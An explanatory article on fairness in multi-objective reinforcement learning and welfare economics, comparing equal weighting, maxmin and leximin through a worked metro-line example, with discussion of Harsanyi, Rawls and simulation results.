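# Fairness across groups in multi-objective decision-making: equal weights, maxmin and adjustable criteria

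## The problem of one decision that affects several groups

Fairness across groups in multi-objective decision-making concerns how a decision system should divide benefits among groups when one decision affects all of them and no option is best for everyone. A city that builds a single metro line will serve some neighbourhoods better than others. A health programme with a small staff has to decide whom to help first, and a company that trains a language model has to choose one model for users who disagree about what makes a good answer. The subject draws on reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a system learns from rewards how to act over a series of steps. It also draws on welfare economics and moral philosophy, where the argument over how to divide benefits is much older.

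### One reward for each group

Reinforcement learning usually starts from a Markov decision process, a model made up of states (the situations the system can be in), actions, the probability of each next state after an action, and a reward. The reward is a single number given after every step. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward.

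A multi-objective decision process changes only the reward, which becomes a list of numbers with one entry per objective. The total becomes a list as well. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, define the value of a policy π in this way:

V(π) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Each r is the list of rewards at one step, E is the average over random outcomes, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. The result is the policy's return vector, which lists the total expected benefit to each group.

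The entries stand for groups when the designer gives each group its own reward function, but the mathematics also allows other objectives. For the operator of a wind farm, the entries might be power output and wear on the turbines. The designer also chooses which groups to include. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, mention the demographic groups of a democracy and the stakeholders in a company, while *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows for stakeholders, resource types or user groups. Hayes and colleagues warn that "Objectives are not agents." Demanding fairness between objectives makes sense when a planner cares about several people and treats each person's interests as an objective. It would make little sense for a traveller weighing cost against comfort, who may care far more about one than the other.

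Planning a metro line is one example. In *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance*, Michailidis, Röpke and colleagues (2026) divide a city (Xi'an or Amsterdam) into a grid of equal cells and assign each cell to a group by its average house price. The state is the place the line has reached, and the action is the direction of the next stretch, with eight to choose from. After each step, the system receives one reward per group, equal to the extra share of that group's travel demand that the new stretch satisfies. They set γ to 1, so the rewards add up, and the return vector of a finished line gives the percentage of each group's demand that the line serves.

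In the health programme that Kim and colleagues study, the state is how engaged each beneficiary currently is, and the action is which beneficiary to contact within a limited budget. One reward function can favour older people, and another can favour people on low incomes. A policy that does well on the first may do badly on the second.

### Five metro lines and the Pareto front

Suppose a city can afford to build only one of five metro lines, and its residents fall into three groups, A, B and C. The table gives the percentage of each group's travel demand that each line would serve. These invented figures are the running example.

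| Metro line | Group A | Group B | Group C | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line 1 | 60 | 20 | 4 | 84 |
| Line 2 | 40 | 28 | 12 | 80 |
| Line 3 | 24 | 20 | 18 | 62 |
| Line 4 | 19 | 19 | 19 | 57 |
| Line 5 | 10 | 50 | 15 | 75 |

Each row is a return vector, and the last column is its sum. The sum adds percentages rather than journeys, so a small group counts as much as a large one.

We can compare some policies without deciding what is fair. One policy Pareto-dominates another if it gives every group at least as high a return and at least one group a higher return. The policies that no other policy dominates make up the Pareto front. Switching from one of these policies to another that helps one group must make some other group worse off.

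All five lines are on the front. Line 1 is the best for A, line 5 is the best for B and line 4 is the best for C, so no line dominates any of these three. To dominate line 2, a line would have to give A at least 40. The only other line that does is line 1, but it gives B 20, less than the 28 B gets from line 2. To dominate line 3, a line would have to give C at least 18. The only other line that does is line 4, but it gives A 19, less than the 24 A gets from line 3.

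So the Pareto test removes none of the lines, although they differ enormously. Line 1 serves 60% of A's demand and 4% of C's, while Line 4 serves everyone equally but rather badly. This problem is not specific to these numbers. Perny, Weng and colleagues (2013), in *Approximation of Lorenz-Optimal Solutions in Multiobjective Markov Decision Processes*, construct a decision process with two objectives in which every deterministic policy is on the Pareto front. When the system makes three choices in a row, the possible return vectors are (0, 7), (1, 6), (2, 5) and so on up to (7, 0). Every vector sums to 7, so one objective can gain only what the other loses. A planner who required only Pareto efficiency would have no reason to choose (3, 4) over (0, 7), and each further choice doubles the number of possible vectors.

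Choosing one policy for several groups is difficult because return vectors have only a partial order. With a single reward, any two policies compare as better, worse or equal, but with several, one policy may be better for A and the other for B, so the planner needs a further principle. Kim and colleagues object to the Pareto front as a practical tool because it corresponds to no particular idea of social welfare, which leaves decision-makers to pick from it without guidance on how to weigh one group's gain against another's loss.

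### Welfare functions, before or after training

A welfare function turns a return vector into one number, so that any two policies can be ranked. The sum of the entries is a welfare function, and so is the lowest entry. Of the five metro lines, line 1 ranks best by the sum and worst by the lowest entry, and the reverse is true of line 4.

If the planner knows the welfare function before training, the system can learn a single policy that maximises it, which is called single-policy learning. In multi-policy learning, the system learns a set of policies, each of which would be best under some welfare function the planner might hold, and someone chooses from the set afterwards. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a water reservoir. Farmers downstream want water stored for the irrigation season, people on the shore want protection from floods, and nobody can write a formula in advance that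 captures what all of them want. The system can learn a set of policies, and the local council can choose one after seeing what each would do. Seeing the results may also change the list of objectives. In another of their examples, a city tells a traffic system to limit overall pollution, finds that the learned policies leave high levels around a school, and adds pollution near schools as a separate objective.

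Most work on fairness has used single-policy learning. Some researchers, including Siddique, Li and Cao (2026) in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, now look for a set of policies that are all fair in some sense but suit different preferences.

When outcomes depend on chance, the planner also has to decide whether to apply the welfare function to the average returns or to the returns from each run. Suppose a policy tosses a coin and then gives two groups either (10, 0) or (0, 10). Its average return vector is (5, 5), so a planner who judges by the lowest entry will score it at 5. But one group gets nothing in every run, so a planner who scores each run and then averages the scores will get 0. Scoring the averages suits decisions that recur many times, because benefits even out, while scoring each run suits decisions that people face once, such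 as a patient's choice of treatment. The metro lines involve no chance, so both methods give them the same scores.

### Three requirements for a fair rule

Only some welfare functions can reasonably be called fair. In *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020) set three requirements for a fair solution, which much of the later work in reinforcement learning repeats. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) presents the same three as properties of a formula.

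**Pareto efficiency** requires the rule to rank one return vector above another whenever the first dominates the second. For example, (11, 11) must rank above (11, 10), even though only the second group gains. *Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that without this requirement, a rule that considered only equality would treat giving every user nothing as just as good as giving every user 100.

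**Impartiality** means that it must not matter which group gets which number, so (14, 6) and (6, 14) are equally good. Siddique and colleagues justify this only by assuming that all objectives count equally. In *Justice, Claims and Prioritarianism* (2016), the legal scholar Matthew Adler uses moral philosophy to defend a matching principle, but only for people who are equally deserving. He also considers how it would have to change if a prudent person had a stronger claim to help than a reckless one. A planner who applies impartiality to groups A, B and C therefore assumes that none of them has a special claim to the metro.

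A fair rule must count a Pigou–Dalton transfer as an improvement. Such a transfer moves some benefit from a better-off group to a worse-off one without reversing their order. For example, moving 4 units improves (14, 6) to (10, 10). Perny and colleagues note that moving more than 8 units would be counterproductive, since the gap would end up wider than at the start. The plain sum does not meet the strict form of this requirement, because both vectors add up to 20.

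The transfer principle is the most morally significant of the three and also the easiest to dispute. The economists Arthur Pigou (1912) and Hugh Dalton (1920) proposed it, and it became a standard axiom in the measurement of income inequality. Adler (2013), in *The Pigou-Dalton Principle and the Structure of Distributive Justice*, argues that it also holds for well-being, provided that the worse-off person is not to blame for being worse off. In this argument, each person has a claim in favour of whichever distribution makes them better off, and claims are more urgent the worse off the claimant is. In a Pigou–Dalton transfer, the better-off person loses exactly what the worse-off person gains and nobody else is affected, so the worse-off person's claim takes priority.

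Adler concedes that other well-known ways of thinking about justice, such as the veil of ignorance, do not clearly support the same conclusion. Behind the veil, people choose a distribution without knowing who they will be. Someone who has an equal chance of being either person, and who cares only about the average result, expects 10 from both (14, 6) and (10, 10) and so has no reason to want the transfer.

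Together, the requirements can settle cases that none of them settles alone. Perny and colleagues compare (11, 11) with (12, 9). Neither dominates the other, and no transfer can turn one into the other because their totals differ. But moving one unit improves (12, 9) to (11, 10), which (11, 11) dominates, so (11, 11) is better than (12, 9).

The three requirements still leave much undecided. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* describes the transfer principle as quite weak, because it covers only even transfers, in which the receiver gains all that the giver loses. Real transfers are seldom even. If the city builds line 2 instead of line 1, A loses 20 points while B and C gain 8 each, so 4 points are lost overall. The three requirements do not rank these two lines. If the city builds line 3 instead of line 2, A loses another 16 points and B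 loses 8, while C gains only 6. The main positions differ on whether such trades are worth making.

### Four positions

Under equal weighting, the planner adds up the groups' returns and chooses the policy with the highest total (line 1). Under maxmin, the planner chooses the policy whose worst-off group gets the highest return (line 4).

Other welfare functions fall between these. They count a gain to any group but give more weight to gains for groups that have less. Nash welfare, for example, is the product of the groups' returns, and line 2 has the highest product.

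The remaining approach is to postpone the choice. The system learns a limited set of policies, and the people responsible choose among them after seeing what each group would get. Michailidis and colleagues include a policy in the set if it passes a test of how evenly it spreads benefits. Kim and colleagues look for a small set that contains a near-best policy for every welfare function in a family.

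## Equal weights for every group

Equal weighting selects line 1, which has the highest total (84) but serves only 4% of group C's travel demand, so the rule needs a good defence. The best-known one is in the economist John Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), which derives the rule of adding up benefits from assumptions about risk.

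### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

The theorem concerns prospects, which are sets of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states its premises as follows:

1. The overall ranking of prospects, from better to worse, obeys expected utility theory.
2. Each person's own ranking, from better to worse for that person, obeys it too.
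3. If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall. This premise is called ex ante Pareto, because it judges prospects before anyone knows the outcome.

Expected utility theory is the standard theory of choice under risk. It assigns each outcome a number, its utility, so that the better prospect is always the one with the higher probability-weighted average utility. Comparing outcomes with gambles determines these numbers. Suppose someone likes bananas best (utility 1) and coconuts least (utility 0). If a strawberry is exactly as good for them as a gamble with a 70% chance of a banana and a 30% chance of a coconut, the strawberry has a utility of 0.7.

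From these premises it follows that the overall value of an outcome is a weighted sum of everyone's utilities:

W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) gives a proof that needs little more than two coin tosses. In the first toss, heads gives both Ann and Bob a fruit they like, and tails gives them neither. In the second, heads gives only Ann her fruit, and tails gives only Bob his. Each person has a 50% chance of getting their fruit in either toss, so by ex ante Pareto the two tosses are equally good. By expected utility theory, the value of a toss is the average of the values of its two outcomes. If we set the value of "neither" at 0, the value of "both" must equal the value of "Ann only" plus the value of "Bob only". When Bob's outcome stays fixed, the overall ranking must follow Ann's, so the value of "Ann only" is Ann's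 utility times a constant, which is her weight.

The premises so far allow unequal weights. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk derive equal weights by adding impartiality, the premise that it makes no difference who has which level of well-being. Everyone's utility must then be on the same scale, so an unweighted sum is enough.

*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) notes that the theorem's original proof contained a mistake, but later authors have supplied several sound ones. The theorem is also robust to violations of the Pareto conditions. In *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, Nascimento (2025) proves that if the overall ranking violates these conditions by at most a fixed amount, it stays within half that amount of a weighted sum.

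Critics have had more success against the premises. In the first coin toss, Ann and Bob end up equal whatever happens, while in the second, one of them is certain to go without. Someone who thinks equality matters in itself will prefer the first and reject the claim that the two tosses are equally good. Greaves accepts that this belief gives a principled reason to deny ex ante Pareto, so an egalitarian can reject the proof at its first step.

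### The argument from impartial choice

Harsanyi's other main argument, from 1953, treats a moral judgment as the choice of an impartial observer behind the veil of ignorance, who has an equal chance of being anyone. If the observer follows expected utility theory, the best society is the one with the highest average utility. William Vickrey had sketched the same idea in 1945. Vickrey's observer keeps their own tastes and is ignorant only of their income, while Harsanyi's also takes on the tastes of whoever they turn out to be.

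Mongin (2001), in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, examines the assumptions behind this argument. The argument moves from impartiality to ignorance, then from ignorance to equal probabilities, and neither step is logically compelling. An observer who knows nothing about their position might assign other probabilities. John Rawls, whose maxmin rule Harsanyi attacked, did not let the chooser use probabilities at all. The argument also requires every observer to agree on how good it is to be a given person in a given situation, since otherwise their sums would differ. Mongin concludes that the argument proves something, but that impartiality is not enough to establish utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being.

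Another objection to both arguments is that they add up utility as measured by gambles, which, as the economist Amartya Sen pointed out, may not be the same as well-being. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give the example of two people who have either 5 units of well-being each, or 10 and 0. Total well-being is the same in both cases. But if utility is the square root of well-being, the utilities add up to about 4.5 in the equal outcome and about 3.2 in the unequal one, so adding up utilities gives priority to the worse-off. Blackorby, Donaldson and Weymark (1980), in *On John Harsanyi's Defences of Utilitarianism*, similarly find that when a planner can fully measure and compare people's well-being, none of Harsanyi's arguments leads to the plain sum of it.

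To close the gap, a defender of Harsanyi has to show that people should be neutral about risks to their own well-being, so that a sure amount is as good as a 50% chance of twice that amount and a 50% chance of nothing. Most people would find that hard to accept. Greaves instead defends Harsanyi by arguing that "well-being" had no exact numerical meaning before decision theory supplied one, so measuring it by gambles is a legitimate way to make it precise.

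I think the arguments make a good case for adding up some quantity, but they do not show which one, so they do not on their own support adding up the entries of a return vector. The metro figures are percentages of travel demand, and the theorem would support choosing line 1 only if every extra percentage point were worth the same to every group, at every level of service.

### Why engineers like sums

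The practical case is easier to make. For any fixed list of weights w, the weighted sum of a policy's returns is

w · V(π) = E[w · r₁ + γ(w · r₂) + γ²(w · r₃) + …]

The system can therefore combine the groups' rewards into one number at each step, with no need to track the groups separately after that. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) explains that this makes the problem an ordinary Markov decision process, which standard methods can solve, and that a single policy with no randomness and no memory of the past is enough.

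Most other welfare functions lack this property. Suppose the first stretch of a metro line gives two groups (3, 0) and the second gives them (0, 3), for a total of (3, 3). The sum across groups is 6 whether we calculate it for each stretch and add the results or calculate it from the totals. The minimum is 0 for each stretch but 3 for the totals. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that non-linear rules of this kind make it hard to write the Bellman equations, which define the value of a state from the next reward and the value of the next state. Most reinforcement learning algorithms depend on these equations.

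Sums also perform well in practice. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, 2022) trained networks on several tasks at once by minimising the plain sum of the task errors. With standard regularisation, this matched or beat much more complex methods. The tasks were not groups of people, so the result concerns ease of training, not fairness. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that many newer multi-objective algorithms are still based on a weighted sum.

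Anyone who has the return vectors can check the result with simple arithmetic. They can also see the exchange rate, one point for A against one point for C, and dispute it. The planner also needs less information. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, observes that a sum requires comparing people's gains and losses but not their levels. To rank line 2 against line 1, the planner has to know that A loses 20 points while B and C gain 8 each, but not which group is worst off. Maxmin requires comparing the groups' levels but not their gains and losses.

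If all the weights are positive, the policy with the highest weighted sum is always on the Pareto front, since any policy that dominated it would have a higher sum. But some policies on the front cannot win under any weights. The 2014 survey describes a mining company that can dig for one mineral, for another, or for a mixture at a poorer site. Suppose the three options yield (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). If the weights add up to 1, the mixture always scores 4, while at least one of the other two scores 5 or more. An owner who prefers the mixture, perhaps to keep two clients happy, cannot express that preference as a weighted sum.

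When policies can be random, a weighted sum can also fail to single out the fair policy. In an example from *FairDICE* (2025), one action gives two objectives (1, 4) and the other gives (3, 1). A welfare function that adds up the logarithms of the average returns is highest for a mixture of the two actions that returns about (1.83, 2.75). The weights implied by that solution give both actions a weighted sum of exactly 2, so every mixture of them gets the same score.

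### Equal weights are not equal outcomes

Equal weights make a point of benefit count the same for every group, but they don't limit how unevenly those points are distributed. Of the five metro lines, line 4 is the most equal, giving each group 19, but equal weights rank it last because its total is the lowest. Siddique and colleagues class the weighted sum as utilitarian, and warn that it may sharply reduce some users' benefits for the sake of overall efficiency. Some machine-learning papers nonetheless treat equal weighting as egalitarian. Michailidis and colleagues list it beside maxmin and write that it "assumes absolute equality in reward distribution", which is mistaken, or at least confusing.

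Equality can also mean an equal say. In *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits*, Caiata, Blair and Larson (2026) divide the probability of choosing equally among people, and each person's share can go only to their favourite option. For the metro, this would mean a lottery with a one-third chance each for line 1 (A's favourite), line 5 (B's) and line 4 (C's). On average, A and B would each get 29.7 and C would get 12.7, for a total of 72. Caiata and colleagues prove that equal say, equal outcomes and the greatest total are in general incompatible, so a promise of "equal treatment" leaves it unclear which one a planner means.

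### Per group or per person

The total of 84 gives each group the same weight, regardless of its size. If A, B and C contain 20%, 30% and 50% of the residents, weighting the groups by these shares gives the average per person.

| Metro line | Sum over groups | Average per person |
|---|---|---|
| Line 1 | 84 | 20 |
| Line 2 | 80 | 22.4 |
| Line 3 | 62 | 19.8 |
| Line 4 | 57 | 19 |
| Line 5 | 75 | 24.5 |

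Line 5 now wins, and line 1 drops to third. A has two-fifths as many people as C, so with equal group weights, each member of A counts two and a half times as much as each member of C.

Harsanyi's arguments concern individuals, so they favour the second column. An observer with an equal chance of being any resident has a 50% chance of belonging to C, but equal group weights give C only a third of the weight. The result under equal group weights also depends on where the planner draws the boundaries. Dividing B into two groups with identical returns changes neither anyone's journey nor the average per person, but it raises the sum for line 1 to 104 and the sum for line 5 to 125, so line 5 wins.

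A city may still have reason to weight groups equally, for example to protect a small minority whose interests would barely affect an average over all residents. But equal group weights give each member of a smaller group more weight than each member of a larger one, and that needs its own justification. When the groups are the same size, weighting groups equally gives the same result as weighting people equally.

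### Diminishing returns

The main objection to any sum is that it doesn't account for how the total is divided among the groups. A line that served 28% of every group's demand would also total 84, so equal weighting would rank it equal to line 1.

Utilitarians can reasonably reply that they add up well-being, and most goods do less for the well-being of people who already have plenty. *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics*, a critical account, describes how Francis Edgeworth and Arthur Pigou used this idea to defend progressive taxation. They argued that a dollar means less to a rich person than to a poor one, so moving it from rich to poor raises total well-being.

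The same reasoning changes the choice of metro line. Suppose a group's well-being is the square root of the percentage of its demand that the line serves. Line 2 now has the highest total, at 15.1, compared with 14.2 for line 1 and 14.1 for line 5. If the planner chooses line 2 instead of line 1, A loses 20 percentage points of service but only 1.42 units of well-being, while C gains 8 points and 1.46 units. The planner still gives every group equal weight and has no special concern for equality.

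The strength of this reply depends on how similar people are. Mongin notes that maximizing the sum of utilities automatically leads to equal incomes if everyone has the same utility function and returns diminish, but calls this a highly particular case. People differ in how much they benefit from the same resources, and maximizing total well-being directs resources to those who benefit more. The economist Lionel Robbins objected that the argument also requires comparing different people's well-being, and he considered such comparisons ethical judgments, not facts. Harsanyi thought critics had greatly exaggerated this difficulty for ordinary goods and misfortunes, though he expected occasional serious mistakes, especially about people from very different backgrounds.

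The reply fails altogether when the system does not measure well-being. A metro planner that receives a reward for each percentage point of demand treats the step from 4 to 5 the same as the step from 59 to 60. A recommender system that counts clicks gives the same weight to a heavy user's thousandth click as to a newcomer's first. The people may experience diminishing returns, but this has no effect on what the system learns.

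The designer can correct for this by converting the returns into well-being before adding them, much as some public appraisals give extra weight to gains for people on low incomes. But the system can then no longer score each step separately and add the scores, so the problem stops being ordinary reinforcement learning. For example, suppose the conversion is a square root and two stretches of line each serve 9% of a group's demand. The square root of the total is about 4.2, while the square roots of the parts add up to 6. Unless the reward was already a fair measure of well-being, the moral case therefore supports adding well-being, while the practical case supports adding the unconverted returns.

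## Maxmin, which puts the worst-off group first

Maxmin avoids the choice between adding well-being and adding unconverted returns, because it adds nothing up. It ranks policies only by the return of the worst-off group, and selects the policy π that maximises

min(V₁(π), V₂(π), …, Vₙ(π))

where Vₖ(π) is the return of group k. If the same increasing function, such as the square root, converts every group's return into well-being, the group with the lowest return also has the lowest well-being, so the ranking of policies stays the same. But the planner still has to assume that a group with 19% of its travel demand served is as well off as any other group with 19%.

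The lowest entries of the five metro lines are 4, 12, 18, 19 and 10, so maxmin selects line 4. Its total is 57, against 84 for line 1.

Plain maxmin does not count gains to groups above the worst-off. Suppose engineers redesigned line 4 to serve 19% of A's demand, 30% of B's and 25% of C's. B and C would gain and A would lose nothing, but the lowest share would still be 19%, so maxmin would rank the old and new designs equally, which violates Pareto efficiency.

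Leximin solves this by breaking ties. The planner sorts each return vector from lowest to highest, then compares the vectors entry by entry until they differ. The redesigned line's sorted vector is (19, 25, 30), which beats (19, 19, 19) at the second entry. Leximin meets all three requirements for a fair rule. It can rank any two policies, but it is not strictly a welfare function, because no formula can score every list of real numbers in a way that reproduces the leximin ranking. No other line's lowest entry is as high as line 4's, so leximin also selects line 4.

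### Rawls's difference principle

Maxmin is also known as the Rawlsian rule, after the philosopher John Rawls. *A Theory of Justice* (Rawls, 1999), a revision of his 1971 book, proposes two principles for a just society. The first gives everyone the same basic liberties, such as the right to vote and freedom of speech. The second allows social and economic inequalities only if they both attach to positions that everyone has a fair chance to hold and bring the greatest expected benefit to the least advantaged. This last condition is the difference principle. The basic liberties take priority, so a society may not trade them for higher incomes.

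The difference principle allows some inequality. Suppose people born into the entrepreneurial class have better prospects than unskilled workers. Rawls would accept this gap as just only if narrowing it would leave the workers even worse off. That might be the case if the hope of higher earnings leads entrepreneurs to innovate in ways that also improve the workers' prospects.

Rawls imagines people choosing these principles behind a veil of ignorance, with no basis for estimating who they are likely to be. He argues that they would choose as a person would for a society "in which his enemy is to assign him his place". This resembles the maximin rule for choice under uncertainty, which judges each option by its worst outcome. In Rawls's illustration, a person has three options:

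- lose $700, or gain $800 or $1,200, depending on circumstances
- lose $800, or gain $700 or $1,400
- gain $500, $600 or $800

The rule selects the last option, because its worst outcome is a gain of $500, while either of the others could lose money.

Rawls accepts that this rule is usually a poor guide. It becomes reasonable when the chooser cannot confidently estimate probabilities, cares little about gains above the minimum the rule secures, and would find the worst outcomes of the other options unacceptable. Rawls thinks the choice of principles for a whole society largely meets these conditions, partly because a society that maximised total benefit might seriously restrict some people's liberty.

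Harsanyi, who let the chooser assign an equal chance to every position, saw this as a mistake about rational choice. In *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, Moehler (2018) argues that the disagreement is about moral ideals instead. Rawls leaves out probabilities to model autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality, while Harsanyi uses equal probabilities to model an impersonal point of view.

A metro planner is in a different position from Rawls's choosers. The planner knows how many people live in each group and can therefore calculate probabilities. Residents of B have good reason to care whether they get 19% or 50%. A poor metro connection is a real disadvantage, but most people could tolerate it.

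Rawls also limits the difference principle to a society's basic institutions. It compares the life prospects of typical members of each social position, measured by goods such as income and wealth. It does not cover someone deciding how to divide goods among needy people they know. Rawls warns that intuitions about such cases may be a poor guide to the design of a society. Likewise, an argument about the design of a society does not show that a city should build line 4.

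### How a system learns a maxmin policy

Reinforcement learning cannot find a maxmin policy by scoring each step separately, because the lowest return depends on the totals. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* solves this by first describing a policy in terms of how often it takes each action in each state. Let d(s, a) be the expected number of times that the policy takes action a in state s, with later visits counting for less. The return of group k is then

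Vₖ = Σ d(s, a) · rₖ(s, a)

where the sum covers every pair of state and action. Doubling a frequency doubles its contribution, so each group's return is a linear function of the frequencies. The maxmin problem becomes:

- maximise c
- subject to Vₖ ≥ c for every group k
- with frequencies that some policy could actually produce

The last condition is also linear. For each state, the discounted number of visits must equal the probability of starting there plus γ times the discounted number of moves into it. Since c can rise only as far as the lowest return, maximising c maximises that return. The problem is a linear programme, which standard software can solve. The frequencies also give the policy. If the system visits a state 10 times and takes an action on 4 of those visits, the policy takes that action there with probability 0.4.

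To write down this programme, the planner must know every reward and every transition probability, which a system that learns by trial and error does not. The researchers therefore turn to the dual, a second linear programme with the same optimal value. The dual searches for group weights that are never negative and add up to 1. For any fixed weights, the rest of the problem is ordinary reinforcement learning on a weighted sum of the rewards. The full dual is:

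minimise over w: [ the highest w · V(π) that any policy π can achieve ]

One way to find the maxmin value is to choose the weights that make the best achievable weighted average of returns as small as possible. A weighted average of a policy's returns is never lower than its lowest return, so for any weights, the best weighted average is at least as high as the maxmin value. If policies may be random, the duality theorem guarantees that some weights make the two equal.

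The table shows each metro line's weighted sum under equal weights and under weights of 0.1 for A, 0.1 for B and 0.8 for C.

| Metro line | Equal weights | Weights 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Line 1 | 28 | 11.2 |
| Line 2 | 26.7 | 16.4 |
| Line 3 | 20.7 | 18.8 |
| Line 4 | 19 | 19 |
| Line 5 | 25 | 18 |

With equal weights, the best score is 28. With most of the weight on C, the best score falls to 19, which line 4 achieves. It cannot fall below 19, because line 4 scores 19 under any weights. Maxmin is therefore also a weighted sum, but its weights are found by solving the problem rather than chosen at the start.

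### When a coin toss is fairer than any single action

The weights alone do not always identify the right policy. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* illustrates this with a problem that has one state and three actions. At every step, the first action gives two groups (3, 0), the second gives them (0, 3) and the third gives them (1, 1). If the system always takes the same action, the third is the fairest, because each group gets 1 per step. But tossing a coin at every step to choose between the first two actions gives each group 1.5 on average, which is the maxmin value.

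The dual gives each group a weight of one half. With these weights, the first and second actions both score 1.5 and the third scores 1. A system that takes an action with the highest score might take the first one every time. It would have found the correct maxmin value, but its policy would leave the second group with nothing, which is the worst possible result for that group.

To prevent this, the researchers add entropy regularization, which rewards the policy for spreading its choices more evenly. A parameter α sets the size of the reward. The best policy then takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(score/α), so actions with equal scores get equal probabilities. When α is 0.1, the system takes each of the first two actions about 49.8% of the time, and each group averages 1.498 per step. When α is 1, it takes the third action 23% of the time, and the average falls to 1.38.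 α therefore has to be small for the policy to come close to the true maxmin policy, because a large α makes it too random.

Entropy also makes the weights easier to learn, because it smooths out the sharp corners that the best weighted sum otherwise has when plotted against the weights. The slope of the smoothed curve in the direction of a group's weight equals that group's return, so gradient descent shifts weight from groups that are doing well to groups that are doing badly.

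The coin toss is fair only because the system repeats it at every step. For a one-off decision, (1, 1) would be the safer choice. A lottery over the five metro lines cannot raise the minimum, even on average, because no line gives C more than 19.

### Results in simulations

The algorithm in *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* alternates between improving its estimate of how good each action is under the current weights and adjusting those weights. To estimate the slope it uses for the adjustment, it tries 20 slightly different sets of weights and fits a straight line to the results.

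The researchers compared this algorithm with equal weighting and with an earlier maxmin method, which aims to maximise the average of the lowest return in each run. In one test, an agent had limited time to collect objects in a maze of four rooms. One object of type 1 lay near one exit, and three objects of type 2 lay near the other. In another test, the agent managed endangered sea otters and their prey, and each population had its own return.

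| Method | Type 1 objects (of 1) | Type 2 objects (of 3) | Sea otters | Prey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maxmin with learned weights | 0.96 | 2.88 | 27 | 38 |
| Earlier maxmin method | 0.64 | 0.60 | 22 | 29 |
| Equal weights | 0.76 | 2.56 | 4 | 87 |

The maze is a poor test of fairness because a single policy can collect all four objects. The two objectives therefore do not conflict, and a perfectly trained system with equal weights would also collect everything. The new algorithm did better because it learned more effectively. The earlier maxmin method did badly because its lowest estimate stayed at zero until the agent happened to collect both types of object, which was rare early in training.

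The otter test involves a conflict between the otters and their prey. Equal weights produced the highest total return, 91 against 65 for maxmin, but left the otters with 4. Maxmin raised the otters' return to 27 but cut the prey's by more than half.

The researchers also simulated a traffic light at a crossroads, with four times as many cars coming from the north and south as from the east and west. Each direction's return was its total waiting time multiplied by a negative constant. The worst direction scored −1,455 with learned weights, −1,837 with the earlier maxmin method and −2,397 with equal weights. The learned weights were 0.43 for north, 0.30 for south, 0.15 for east and 0.12 for west. When the researchers switched off weight learning, the gap between the busy and quiet roads widened again.

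This result may not be fairer to drivers. The rewards measure the total wait on each road, so a busy road can be the "worst-off group" just because it has more cars. If the totals were equal, each driver on a quiet road would wait about four times as long as a driver on a busy one. A planner who wanted to protect the worst-off drivers would need to use the average wait per car.

### Large losses for small gains

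The main objection to maxmin is that it lets any gain to the worst-off group justify any loss to better-off groups. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, gives the example of two patients with pneumonia and only enough antibiotic for one. One is otherwise healthy and would recover fully with the drug, while the other has terminal cancer and would live a few months longer. According to Harsanyi, the difference principle requires giving the drug to the cancer patient, who is worse off, even though it would help the other patient much more.

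In another of Harsanyi's examples, an extremely expensive treatment would slightly improve the condition of one person with a severe intellectual disability. Society can pay for it only by denying higher education to some of its most brilliant members. Harsanyi argues that the difference principle requires the treatment, no matter how many people are denied an education or how much they wanted one.

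Maxmin likewise selects metro line 4 over line 3, although C gains 1 point while A loses 5 and B loses 1. It would still select line 4 even if line 3 served 90% of A's demand and 90% of B's.

Harsanyi also argues that people who follow the maximin rule act as if they were certain, or nearly certain, to end up worst off. We can check this for the metro using the dual weights. An observer who maximizes expected return would choose line 4 only if they put their chance of belonging to group C at about 75% or more. An impartial observer, who assumes an equal chance of belonging to each group, would put it at 33%. Harsanyi is therefore right that no impartial observer of his kind would choose line 4, although Rawls would deny that the choice should depend on probabilities.

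Leximin does little to answer the objection. It compares options by their second-worst-off group only when they tie exactly on the worst-off group, and exact ties are rare when a system estimates returns from experience. A gain of 0.01 to the worst-off group still outweighs any loss to the others.

Rawls considers a version of the objection in which the justice of giving the better-off another billion dollars depends on whether the worst-off gain or lose a penny. He replies that such choices do not arise in practice, because equal liberties, fair opportunities and open competition tend to keep inequalities in check. He also expects that changes that help the worst-off will often help those in the middle.

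This may be true of a whole economy, but not of a list of metro lines. Replacing line 1 with line 4 helps C but makes A and B worse off. The planner's trade-offs depend on the engineering options and can be extreme.

Rawls's other reply, which Harsanyi quotes from a 1974 paper, is that maximin "is a macro not a micro principle". Harsanyi responds that his examples work just as well on a large scale. A health service may have to decide whether to give priority to the patients who would benefit most or to the most hopelessly ill, and the decision can affect hundreds of thousands of people. He asks what number of people could mark the point where the moral principles change.

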